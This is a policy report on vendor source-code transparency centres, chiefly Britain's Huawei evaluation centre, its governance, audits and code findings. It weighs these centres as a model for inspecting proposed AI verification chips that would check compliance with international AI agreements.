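# Vendor source-code transparency centres as a model for reviewing AI verification chips

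## What controlled-access code review is

Controlled-access code review lets approved outsiders inspect the secret code or design of a supplier's product, on terms that stop them from taking it away or publishing it. Governments use it when they depend on equipment from a company that a rival government may be able to influence and that will not publish how the equipment works. By then the equipment is often already in the network, so rejecting it would be costly.

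Britain got into that position with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer. According to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei won work on BT's major network upgrade in 2004 and later signed contracts with Vodafone, EE, O2, TalkTalk, Virgin Media and Sky. Huawei opened HCSEC, a laboratory in England, under a 2010 agreement with the government, and the government-chaired Oversight Board supervised it. Choosing a different supplier would mostly have shifted the concern to that supplier. The Board observed that "virtually every telecommunications network worldwide incorporates foreign technology", and that most manufacturers build some of their equipment in China, wherever they are based.

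### The terms, on one example

A router directs traffic through a network, and one small piece of its software checks the password an engineer types to change the settings.

Programmers write the check as source code, a few lines in a language people can read, which compare the typed password with the stored one and open the settings if the two match. In a step called the build, a chain of other programs translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the router's processor runs. The customer normally receives only the binary. An analyst can reconstruct something like source code from it, but the build discards the programmers' comments and most of the names they gave things.

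If the password check copies what the user types into a space meant for 64 characters without measuring it first, a longer entry spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters well may take over the router. A flaw that an attacker can exploit like this is called a vulnerability. If the check also accepts a second, fixed password that someone added on purpose as a hidden way in, that is a backdoor. The two differ in intent, which is rarely visible in code. A missing length check looks the same whether a programmer forgot it or a spy left it out, so anyone hunting for backdoors also has to look for ordinary mistakes.

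Assurance is justified confidence that someone understands a risk and is managing it. Officials express it in degrees, so a reviewer who has read the login check and tried to break it might claim high assurance about the login and none about the rest of the router. The Oversight Board also used degrees when it concluded for 2014–15 that HCSEC had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei's part in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". This was a judgement about risk to the country and did not mean that the products had no flaws.

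### Between a sealed product and a published one

The simplest arrangement for the supplier is to hand over only the product. Testers can then observe how the router responds to odd passwords, malformed traffic or hours of random input. They would probably find the flaw with long passwords, because a hundred-character entry may crash the router. They would almost certainly not guess the second password. If it has 12 characters, drawn at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard, there are $95^{12} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 17 million years. Taking the binary apart improves the odds a good deal, because it must contain the code that checks for the second password, but the testers then have to reconstruct the design without help from the people who wrote it.

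At the far end, the supplier publishes everything. Anyone can read the line that accepts the second password, with any tools and for as long as they like, and a government can pick reviewers whom the supplier would never have admitted. But the supplier gives up secrecy, so competitors can copy the code, and attackers can search for the missing length check alongside the defenders. Publishing a clean login check is also no evidence that the router in the rack runs it.

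Controlled-access review lies between these two. Approved reviewers see the source code, including the second password, but competitors and the public do not. The supplier usually pays for the premises and for engineers to explain the code, and accepts that outsiders will learn some of the code's weaknesses. Everyone else sees the reviewers' conclusion but not the evidence for it, so they can trust the product no more than they trust the reviewers.

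### Three forms of review

A resident laboratory is a permanent centre whose own staff test a supplier's products all year. The leading example is HCSEC, which opened in Banbury in November 2010, funded by Huawei and staffed by security-cleared people. Because the centre was permanent, its staff could test both a router alone on a bench and equipment as a particular phone company had wired it into its network.

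A visitor room is a supplier-run site where approved guests read code for a limited time. In October 2017, after the US Department of Homeland Security had banned federal agencies from using its products, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky promised three such rooms, which it called "transparency centers". Meyer (2017) wrote in *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again* that the practice was not uncommon among big software firms with government contracts, and that Microsoft let governments inspect its code to assure them that Windows had no backdoors.

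Compulsory review is code inspection that a state requires before a foreign product can be sold or used there. The best-known examples in the 2010s came from Russia. A Reuters investigation in The Japan Times (2017) found that Cisco, IBM, SAP and other Western companies were giving in to Russian demands to see the source code of firewalls, antivirus programs and software containing encryption before allowing the products into the country. US trade lawyers say China sometimes sets the same condition for imports of commercial software, according to a Reuters report in The Hindu.

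The most current case is in India, where makers of surveillance cameras must submit hardware, software and source code to government laboratories, partly because of alarm about Chinese surveillance, according to Reuters' *India's alarm over Chinese spying rocks the surveillance industry* (2025). The rule applies to all makers, including Motorola and Bosch, as heise online's *India has surveillance cameras extensively checked before sale* pointed out, but its effects have been very uneven. Krishnan (2026), in *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other*, dates the exclusion of Chinese companies to 1 April 2026, when the certification rules came to cover every connected camera on sale. Chinese firms had held about a third of the market until then. By September, Indian firms had certificates for 196 network camera models, according to Business Standard's *Homegrown firms rush to fill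 network camera gap as Chinese players blocked* (2026). A state that can make a review compulsory can also use it to close a market, and outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a review is meant to check products or to keep them out.

A mandatory review can take place in a laboratory that either the vendor or the state controls. In Russia, the head of the testing firm Echelon said that its engineers read code in laboratories that the companies controlled, where nobody could alter or transfer data. This works like a vendor's visitor room, except that a vendor that refuses the review cannot sell its product. In India, makers send their code to state laboratories, so they no longer control access to it and rely on the state to keep it from spreading further.

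### Chips that would check an AI agreement

An AI verification chip would be a chip, or part of one, that records or limits what AI hardware does so that other parties can check compliance with an agreement. Such an agreement might forbid training an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations unless the model first passes certain safety tests. The best-developed design for enforcing such a rule is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how it would work: a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip and keeps a running count of operations. This would let a developer prove a narrow claim and keep the rest private. IFP, an American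 policy institute, gives the example of proving that a model passed certain safety evaluations without exposing sensitive information.

The party that must show it is complying is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each state would be both. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the worst case for each role, with a prover that colludes with all its domestic companies to run forbidden work undetected, and an equally well-resourced verifier that wants to steal the prover's models, code and training data. Each side therefore has the buyer's problem and its own reason to look inside the chip. The verifier needs to know that nobody can make the counter skip, for example by sending a secret signal that pauses it, much like the router's second password. The prover needs to know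 that a device sitting next to its most valuable secrets has no hidden way of sending them out. One of the two states may well also be home to the company that designed the chip, which has trade secrets it does not want to publish.

AI verification chips are still at the research stage. Ansari (April 2026) classes on-chip counting of operations as "requires R&D", notes that there are no functional prototypes, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, with another four years before enough of the chips are in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists on-chip verification in four. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, stated in late November that the available mechanisms "vary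 in maturity" and need more research and testing. Diplomacy is no further along. Washington and Beijing agreed in September on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but neither sets a limit that a chip could check.

The hardware that people are testing mostly sits outside the AI chip. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 processors. The taps copy the data passing along a cable so that someone can later check it against the owner's account of the work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

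The closest thing in commercial use is a location check. Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, Udinmwen (2026) reported on 3 December in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool is meant to keep advanced chips out of restricted countries, so it serves one government's export controls, and a treaty partner would learn little about what a chip computes from its location. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) expect such methods to take about a year to put in place and think they could also help monitor future international agreements.

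Researchers disagree about whether inspecting a verification chip would be worthwhile. FlexHEG's designers recommend an open-source security processor for the enclosure, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that component's design would be public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also calls for open-source, heavily vetted security designs inside AI chips, though it lists untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges. Cankaya's proposal treats any information-processing chip that the relying state did not make at home as untrusted "even if inspected". Instead, the two sides compare the outputs of separate devices, each trusted by its own maker. If Cankaya is right, even the best-run review would add little, because the case for controlled access to verification chips depends on inspection being able to persuade a rival to trust them.

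### Five questions for any review

A ministry that buys routers and a state that relies on a rival's verification chip need answers to the same questions.

1. Is the disclosure complete? Reviewers may read the login check line by line and never learn of a maintenance program, elsewhere on the router, that opens the same settings.
2. Is the disclosed design sound? Someone has to notice one missing length check in a very large body of code, and to judge whether the carelessness behind it is typical.
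3. Is it what the supplier shipped? A flawless reading of the wrong code is worth nothing. The supplier could show a clean login check and build the router's binary from another version, or could do so by accident.
4. Will it stay so after updates? Next month's software may replace the login check altogether. A chip's circuits are fixed at manufacture, but many chips also run small programs that their makers can change later.
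5. Can the reviewer be trusted? Whoever finds the missing length check can report it to the supplier or pass it to an intelligence service.

Concerns about the fifth question have already ended some reviews. Several of the firms that tested Western products for Russian regulators had current or past links to the Russian military, according to their own websites. Security experts warned that states could use what they learned from such reviews in attacks. In October 2017 the American security company McAfee said it would no longer let foreign governments read its source code, according to Reuters' *McAfee's Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017).

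## How the UK's Huawei evaluation centre was run

HCSEC's reviewers were Huawei employees who held the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Britain and Huawei agreed to this unusual arrangement because Britain needed to trust the reviewers to report whatever they found in Huawei's equipment, and Huawei needed to feel safe giving them access to its source code.

### Why Huawei opened a laboratory in England

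BT told government officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in its £10 billion network upgrade, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies. BT signed the contract with Huawei in 2005, and officials first told ministers about the security concerns in 2006. Officials had known that the government could legally intervene, but thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would be too serious.

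For the first few years BT handled the risk itself, with help from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In 2010, when Huawei was also selling to other phone companies, the government suggested an evaluation centre, and Huawei agreed in writing to set one up. The centre was meant to extend BT's kind of protection to the rest of the industry, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013). Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate, since a good record in Britain would help it win over other governments.

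The Cabinet Office told the committee that HCSEC should reduce the risk of using Huawei equipment to roughly that of using equipment from established manufacturers, including large American ones. GCHQ said that nobody could go through more than a million lines of code and be sure they had found everything. It also relied on network designs that limited where Huawei equipment could sit, security terms in the phone companies' contracts, and its own technical work on Huawei products.

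The centre's staff needed the code for both each product and the common software platform beneath it, but Huawei did not start releasing the two together until March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened. GCHQ called this a "major issue". It also reported that senior Huawei staff had sometimes pushed back to reduce the cost of the arrangement. By January 2013 the centre had 22 employees. Phone companies could choose whether to use it, and only three of the five that bought from Huawei did.

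### The dispute over who should employ the reviewers

The committee had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. When it learned that Huawei employed the staff, it called the arrangement "self-policing" and strongly recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. If that proved impossible, it wanted GCHQ to oversee and audit the work and the government to have a say in choosing the staff.

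GCHQ defended staffing the centre with Huawei employees on two main grounds. They could press Huawei's engineers in China to write better code, which outside contractors in other countries had lacked the influence to do. They could also use Huawei's internal defect database, which the company almost never opened to outsiders. GCHQ added that the centre's director, a former GCHQ deputy director with 40 years' experience, had full control of budgets and hiring.

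The committee was unconvinced and replied that better engineering gives no extra protection against a flaw planted on purpose. It also considered the comparison with contractors irrelevant, because it was proposing GCHQ staff. Huawei might well hide its defect database from competitors, it said, but this did not apply to GCHQ, which was not a competitor.

The government promised a review by the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, and published a summary, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (UK Government, 2013), in December 2013. Darroch accepted that the staff's position appeared to create conflicts of interest, but concluded that they should remain Huawei employees. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers whose technology went into its products, which would complicate access for outsiders. GCHQ might also expose taxpayers to commercial liabilities if it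 placed itself between Huawei and its British customers.

The point about suppliers is stronger than anything GCHQ had told the committee. Reviewers who can read Huawei's own code but not the parts it licenses from others cannot see the whole product. GCHQ could in principle have signed similar agreements itself, but it would have had to negotiate a great many.

Darroch did adopt the committee's fallback proposal. Until then, GCHQ could only veto appointments, by refusing security clearance. Darroch wanted GCHQ to lead the choice of senior staff, and recommended an annual audit and an Oversight Board chaired by GCHQ. The Board began work in early 2014.

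### How Huawei and the government divided control

Huawei owned and funded the centre, under a budget it agreed with HCSEC each year. A letter of authority from Huawei allowed HCSEC's managing director to handle spending, hiring and purchasing. The building had to meet the government's standards for a secure facility.

The government's main means of control over the staff was Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires for frequent, uncontrolled access to secret material. Every employee had to be a British national and pass this vetting, which typically took six months. During that time, new recruits worked under escort, and colleagues who already had clearance checked everything they did. GCHQ sponsored the clearances until 2016, when it set up the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which took over its dealings with HCSEC.

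Vetting made hiring difficult. The HCSEC Oversight Board recorded in 2015 that some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaires, and that two people had left in the previous year, one of them dismissed, because they had not engaged properly with the process. Others were delayed by a government backlog, and the Board preferred to let them work under supervision rather than leave posts empty.

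GCHQ chaired the selection panel for the three most senior posts, but the panel's choice had to be unanimous, so GCHQ could not impose a candidate. For the first appointment under these rules, Huawei drafted the job description and GCHQ approved it. The panel consisted of two GCHQ officials and Huawei's global cyber security officer, John Suffolk, who had previously been the British government's chief information officer. They chose David Pollington, a security specialist who had spent 12 years at Microsoft, and Pollington then flew to Shenzhen for Huawei to ratify the appointment. The government complained that the process was slow and too complex.

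NCSC had more freedom in deciding what HCSEC examined. The phone companies, NCSC and HCSEC ranked equipment by risk, and one of NCSC's technical directors signed off the year's programme. Later changes needed the agreement of NCSC and the phone companies concerned. A service agreement set deadlines for Huawei to deliver the hardware and code HCSEC asked for, to stop the company from slowing a review by holding back material. The Board withheld the agreement's text as commercially sensitive.

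### The Oversight Board

The head of NCSC chaired the Board, and Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei, was deputy chair. In 2015 six of its 11 members were government officials, three came from Huawei (counting HCSEC's managing director) and the other two worked for BT and Vodafone. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) lists five officials and four people from Huawei, so the government no longer had a majority.

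Huawei's seats mattered little in ordinary disagreements, because the Board worked by consensus and GCHQ made the final decision if that failed. They mattered more for changes to the rules, since all members had to confirm any change to the terms of reference in writing. This let Huawei block a formal extension of the Board's powers. The chair and deputy chair also had to agree on the auditor.

The Board set HCSEC's objectives, commissioned reviews of its independence and competence, and could hold an extraordinary meeting if a dispute threatened its work. It could not run the centre day to day, supervise Huawei's engineering worldwide or tell phone companies what to buy. Its main product was an annual report to the National Security Adviser, who passed it to the National Security Council and informed the Intelligence and Security Committee.

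The oversight board, which included Huawei executives, unanimously approved its reports on 2014, 2019 and 2020. The last two harshly criticised Huawei's software. This is good evidence that the company did not use its seats to suppress bad news, though outsiders cannot tell what members softened in drafting.

### What about 40 people could cover

HCSEC grew quickly in its first decade, and the number of product evaluations it completed grew faster. A product evaluation tests the security of one product on its own.

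| Year | Staff | Product evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 |

The jump after 2014 probably overstates the growth in real scrutiny. From 2015, HCSEC planned to have ordinary software testers run automated tools on products, while its scarcer security analysts concentrated on deep research and on evaluating installed networks. A product evaluation in 2019 may therefore have been less thorough than one in 2014.

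NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate every relevant product in Britain at least once every two years. HCSEC was meeting that target in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). That year it also evaluated four complete network installations and took on unplanned work for NCSC, including checks on whether Huawei's fixes were effective. Six people resigned during 2019, and at the lowest point HCSEC had 34 employees, although it had a budget for about 40.

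The target measured how many products the reviewers got through, not how closely they looked. NCSC acknowledged that the analysts could not have done their job without software that scanned entire products. HCSEC wrote much of this software itself. One tool searched for repeats of known flaws, and others picked out risky areas for people to study. A product that HCSEC had "evaluated" was therefore one that software had scanned in full and analysts had read in selected parts.

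The pandemic cut output in 2020 because staff could do their core work only inside the secure building, where social distancing limited their numbers. They completed 24 product evaluations, five evaluations of installed networks and one report on software quality. The Board called this "a reasonable cross section" of what British networks were using.

### What Ernst & Young tested

Each year the Board hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young, at the government's expense, to assess whether HCSEC could operate without undue influence from the rest of Huawei. The auditors, who held Developed Vetting clearance for the later audits, examined finance, staffing, purchasing, evaluation planning, Huawei's cooperation and the reporting of results. In each area they identified the rules meant to protect HCSEC's independence and tested whether people had followed them during the year.

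Nobody in Huawei outside HCSEC was supposed to see a report before NCSC and the phone companies did. For 2019, the auditors found three cases in which Huawei had received its copy first, all concerning low-impact problems. By the time the Board published this finding, a change to HCSEC's reporting system had made a repeat impossible.

The first audit, which the Board received in January 2015, found that Huawei's British management had been calculating HCSEC staff's annual bonuses. HCSEC's managers learned the amounts only after the company had issued them. Two years earlier, GCHQ had assured Parliament that technical staff were "managed entirely within the Cell", its name for the centre, and that no Chinese national influenced their bonuses. The Board rated the problem as low risk, and HCSEC's managers gained the right to review bonuses before payment. The episode is still a good argument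 for the audit, because checking the paperwork revealed a problem that GCHQ's informal assurance had missed.

The Board and Ernst & Young agreed to leave several large areas out of the audit. Ernst & Young did not assess whether the overall arrangement was sensible, or HCSEC's technical ability, the competence of its staff or the quality of its testing. It did not examine who could enter the building or log in to its computers, or how well the centre would recover from a disaster. It also took the annual budget as given. A clean audit therefore meant only that Huawei had not interfered through the channels the auditors examined. The exclusion of computer access matters most here, because Huawei could have used that access to learn what the reviewers were finding without breaking any reporting rule.

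NCSC reviewed HCSEC's technical competence for the Board every year, and for 2019 and 2020 it called the centre's expertise world-class. NCSC was well qualified to judge, and its criticism of Huawei's products shows no sign that it wanted to please the company. But it had also led the senior appointments and approved the work programme, so it was assessing a centre it had helped to shape. No body independent of both NCSC and Huawei published a judgement on the testing itself.

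### The weak points in the record

The most common complaint was that Huawei delivered late. In 2019 it missed the agreed deadline for 5 of HCSEC's 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests. One of the late software deliveries held up a scheduled review until the managing director stepped in. In 2020 Huawei was late with 6 of 9 hardware requests. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted that auditors had reported similar lateness in previous years and that the problem was still unresolved.

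Two-thirds is a high proportion, but the total was very small and it was a pandemic year. The Board was satisfied that the delays had not affected HCSEC's work, and it was willing to accept "small deviations" on that condition. However, the deadlines were meant to keep Huawei from having an easy way to obstruct a review, and the Board named no penalty for missing them.

A second failure concerned the managing director's authority over money, staff and purchasing. Huawei's letter delegating that authority expired on 20 December 2020, and the auditors found during their year-end work in January 2021 that no new letter had replaced it. Huawei had issued one by the time the Board reported in June, and HCSEC had kept to the budget set at the start of the year, so the lapse may have made no practical difference. But it shows that HCSEC's independence depended on a document that Huawei had to renew.

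The Board's most serious complaint was that in 2020 "a contractual matter", which it did not describe, in practice limited NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC analysed. The Board attributed the problem to uncertainty over a telecommunications security bill then before Parliament. It said that no contract or negotiation should unduly constrain NCSC's decisions. It reported that Huawei "understands" this position, but did not say that Huawei agreed with it.

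Ernst & Young's four findings for 2020 covered the letter, the late deliveries, three staff still awaiting clearance and some missing monthly progress reviews, but not the contractual matter. The auditors concluded that the controls had worked effectively, and the Board said in the same report that HCSEC's independence had operated "robustly". Both statements can be true if independence means that headquarters did not interfere with the laboratory. But a buyer also needs to be able to choose what the laboratory examines, and the Board had just recorded a failure on that point.

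### The move to a new company, and the silence since 2021

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to listed companies. It later added Huawei's British subsidiary, and with it HCSEC. As a result, the laboratory, one of Britain's main safeguards against Huawei, had trouble obtaining some of the tools and equipment it needed to test the company's products.

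Huawei and NCSC agreed that the only way to keep the centre going was to transfer it to another company. On 1 November 2020 HCSEC moved to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which existed solely to hold it and was not on the American list. Huawei remained the indirect parent, and the rules protecting HCSEC's independence stayed the same. The new company's filings at Companies House, the official British company register, show that Sir Andrew Cahn, a former senior civil servant, joined its board on the day of the transfer and left on 31 October 2023.

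The Board expected less new work because in July 2020 NCSC had advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products. Huawei told the Board that HCSEC would continue under the existing model for 2021.

The Board's last published report dates from June 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relayed a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication, and added that work in Banbury was continuing. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reported that it was unclear whether the Board was still writing reports. The science and technology ministry has since said that the committee's examination of Huawei's equipment has ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters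 Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The public cannot tell from that phrase who now checks HCSEC's independence, or whether anyone does.

The laboratory's company was still active in the first half of 2026 and had filed accounts up to the end of 2024, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a commercial copy of register data. It is unclear from the public record whether the laboratory's staff were still testing Huawei products in 2026. There was still equipment to test, because the last deadline for phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment and services is in 2027, as Bryant (2024) told Parliament on the ministry's behalf in *Huawei*.

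## What the reviewers found in Huawei's code

HCSEC reported several hundred flaws and other problems in Huawei's equipment in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic programming mistakes. NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state was behind them. The Board still gave a less favourable verdict in 2018 because it had come to doubt that anyone could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment over the long term.

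### How an evaluation worked

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* describes product evaluation as "relatively mechanistic". Testers generally didn't know where a phone company would install the product. They probed its external connections for weaknesses, compared it with the security settings Huawei had declared, and ran automated tools over some of the code. The centre mainly used this method for minor updates to products it had already examined and for equipment that attackers would struggle to reach. During the trial phase, up to 2015, widely available scanning software was enough to find some of the problems.

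In a solution evaluation, analysts imitated a phone company's whole network in the laboratory, using its real settings where they could get them, and then attacked it. They started with a list of "areas of interest", drawn from the company's description of its network, earlier flaws, and flaws in other products that shared code, and they revised the list as they learned more. Testing the whole network could reveal problems that testing a product on its own would miss. For example, a maintenance connection that is harmless on an isolated router becomes dangerous if the phone company has left it open to its customers. Each evaluation took so much work that HCSEC aimed for only four a year.

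The laboratory copies were called reference networks. HCSEC's first building was too small to keep several set up at once, so staff lost time taking one down to build the next. The new building, ready in November 2018, solved this problem.

HCSEC based its yearly programme on a risk ranking, which depended on how much damage a break-in could do and how easily an attacker could reach the equipment. It used no factors specific to Huawei. The radio access network (base stations and the equipment that controls them) carried significant risk, so HCSEC gave it a matching share of its effort.

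Before anyone read the code, an HCSEC tool picked out the parts that went into the build, because Huawei delivered much more source code than any one product used. The HCSEC Oversight Board listed several other tools in 2015. Taint analysis follows data that comes from outside, such as a typed password, and reports where it reaches a sensitive operation without a check. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like $x$ in algebra, and works out which values lead the program down each path. Applied to the router's login check, it could expose the hidden second password, because one path to the settings opens only when $x$ equals that fixed text. But every yes-or-no decision can double the number of paths, so 30 decisions in a row can produce about a billion paths ($2^{30}$). Analysts can therefore use the method on a login check but not on a whole base station.

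### Several hundred flaws a year

HCSEC sent its results to NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, except in rare cases when it held back details from Huawei. In 2015, three of the problems it found were serious enough to need special action on phone companies' live systems.

The types of flaw changed little from year to year. Some were overflows, like the one caused by the router's overlong password, in parts of the equipment that handled messages from the public. Others let a malformed message crash the equipment, weakened its encryption or left a default password in place. Many were high-impact, and newer versions still contained some serious flaws that HCSEC had already reported, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

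The number of flaws found each year is a poor guide to whether Huawei was improving. HCSEC did 44% more product evaluations in 2018 than in 2017, and NCSC thought the number of flaws had grown roughly in proportion. It attributed the 2019 increase to HCSEC's growing skill and to some very badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

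The Board concluded in its first two reports that the risks from Huawei's involvement in critical networks had been adequately managed. It reached the same conclusion in 2017, according to the UK Government's summary of that year's report.

In 2016 the Board reported that basic errors had fallen markedly over five years, but that the code was still below industry good practice. HCSEC was finding functions that copied text without limiting its length, and minor updates that contained large changes.

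The verdict changed in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, which offered "only limited assurance". This was mainly because HCSEC could not yet show that the code it reviewed was the code in use, and because the makers of some third-party software in Huawei's products would soon stop supporting it. NCSC stressed that HCSEC's staff and skills were not the problem.

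The Board repeated its finding of "limited assurance" in 2019, when it saw no material progress, and in 2020, when it saw limited progress. In 2021 it reported "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software, although Huawei had made sustained progress in fixing individual faults. Its conclusions no longer used the phrase "limited assurance", and NCSC expected to be able to give better assurance in future if a new telecommunications security law worked as intended. NCSC based this expectation on the law, not on anything HCSEC had found in the code.

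In 2019 and 2020, the Board said that "limited assurance" was "not a comment" on the security of British networks at the time, which was a matter for the phone companies, the regulator and the government. The phrase also did not mean that the networks had become more vulnerable than the year before. Phone companies had designed most of their networks so that attackers could reach little of the equipment, which made the flaws harder to exploit.

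The Board was judging whether the risk could be managed over the long term, but its wording varied. In 2018 it gave limited assurance that the risks "have been" sufficiently mitigated, and in 2019 that they "can be" in the long term. The 2019 report also described limited assurance as a judgement on whether HCSEC could keep supplying useful security information. A minister could easily have understood the assurance in any of these three ways.

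Even limited assurance was possible only because people in Britain, thanks largely to HCSEC, understood the defects in the installed equipment fairly well. NCSC could tell Huawei how to fix them if necessary. It could not do this for products HCSEC had not examined, which it thought were highly likely to have new problems. NCSC was therefore more worried about new equipment than about old equipment with known flaws.

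### Two versions of a base station

The Board's most detailed published evidence came from comparing two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the radio equipment that phones connect to. The Board asked HCSEC to examine them in June 2018. Huawei had meant the later version to include all its engineering improvements. NCSC hoped for a broad and consistent improvement, though it did not expect the later version to be flawless. Comparing two versions of one product is a fairer test than counting flaws from year to year, because the same laboratory examines both.

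Part of the comparison covered OpenSSL, a free, widely used package for encrypting connections. It often handles data from strangers, so its users need to install new versions when someone finds a flaw. This is easy if a product contains one copy, but if it contains dozens, engineers have to find and update each of them, and any copy they miss stays open to attack.

| OpenSSL in the base station software | Earlier version | Later version |
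|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, of 4 OpenSSL versions | 6, of 2 OpenSSL versions |
| Partial copies | 304, of 14 OpenSSL versions | 17, of 3 OpenSSL versions |
| Smaller fragments | from 10 OpenSSL versions | from 10 OpenSSL versions |

Cutting the number of full OpenSSL copies from 70 to 6 was a real improvement. But the later version still contained fragments of OpenSSL code and OpenSSL files that Huawei's programmers had altered, and it appeared to contain code vulnerable to 10 known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Descriptions of these flaws were already public, so an attacker would not have had to discover them.

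The problem went beyond one product. At Huawei's site in Shanghai, NCSC picked OpenSSL as a test case and had queries run on the company's live development database. Huawei's rules allowed its engineers to use an "unmanageable number" of OpenSSL versions, including some unsupported ones with known flaws.

HCSEC also checked how the software handled memory on a circuit board that processed messages from outside. Much of this kind of software is written in C, whose older standard functions for copying memory and for copying or assembling text do not check whether the result will fit in the space set aside for it. Safer variants take the size of that space as an input and do not write past it. Huawei's own coding rules, compulsory since 2013, called for safe memory handling.

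| Job of the function | Calls to safe variants | Calls to unsafe variants | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a block of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
| Copy a piece of text | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| Assemble text from parts | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

An unsafe call does no harm if the programmer has checked the length first, but programmers can forget. The board had about 1,200 unsafe calls, so if programmers had forgotten the check in one case in a hundred, there would have been 12 places where an overlong message could spill into neighbouring memory. The figures cover only direct calls, so the true number of unsafe calls was probably higher.

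HCSEC's most troubling finding was that some programmers had kept the name of a safe copying function but changed what it did. The original function took the destination, the space available there, the source and the amount to copy. The redefined version ignored the space available and called the ordinary unsafe copy function. Anyone reading the code would see the safe function's name and not look further.

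Another redefinition kept the safety check but made it useless by using the amount to be copied as the size of the space. If a 100-character message arrives for a 64-character space, the function checks that 100 is no more than 100 and copies the whole message. The last 36 characters overwrite memory used for something else.

The Board said that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". They may instead have wanted old code to pass a new rule with as little work as possible. Either way, a reviewer who searched the source code for forbidden names would have missed the problem. This didn't affect HCSEC's count of calls because HCSEC used the binary, where the build had already replaced each name with the function it stood for.

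The comparison also revealed subtler faults. Programmers often confused signed integers, which can be negative, with unsigned integers, which cannot. A length of −1 can pass a check that it is under 64. If the copy function then reads it as a 32-bit unsigned integer, the length becomes 4,294,967,295 and the function tries to copy about four billion characters. Code-scanning tools warn about such mistakes, but HCSEC found that Huawei's programmers had wrongly switched off some of these warnings.

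Huawei had improved on several of these measures, including the number of unsafe calls. NCSC was still not satisfied, because the later version, which was supposed to show the effect of the improvements, had many major defects.

### The outdated operating system

Many of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old operating system bought from another company. All the programs on it shared one area of memory, so an attacker who broke into any of them could take over the rest. The supplier's normal support was due to end in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep many of the products in service after that.

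NCSC discovered the problem during a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017. Huawei had not noticed it, and took 18 months to start fixing the equipment in British networks. In the meantime Huawei bought extended support from the supplier, but this did not address the shared memory, and American sanctions later put the support in doubt. The fix was to replace the boards or move them to Huawei's own Linux-based operating system. In 2019 NCSC examined Huawei's plans for maintaining that system and found them unsustainable too.

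The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2021 that Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life in 2020, leaving 25% that were still in use, still in support and in need of work. The Board called the progress "remarkable" for a pandemic year, since engineers often had to visit the equipment in person. But only 52% had been fixed, and the Board did not say how many of the 23% were still running.

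### The flaws of 2019

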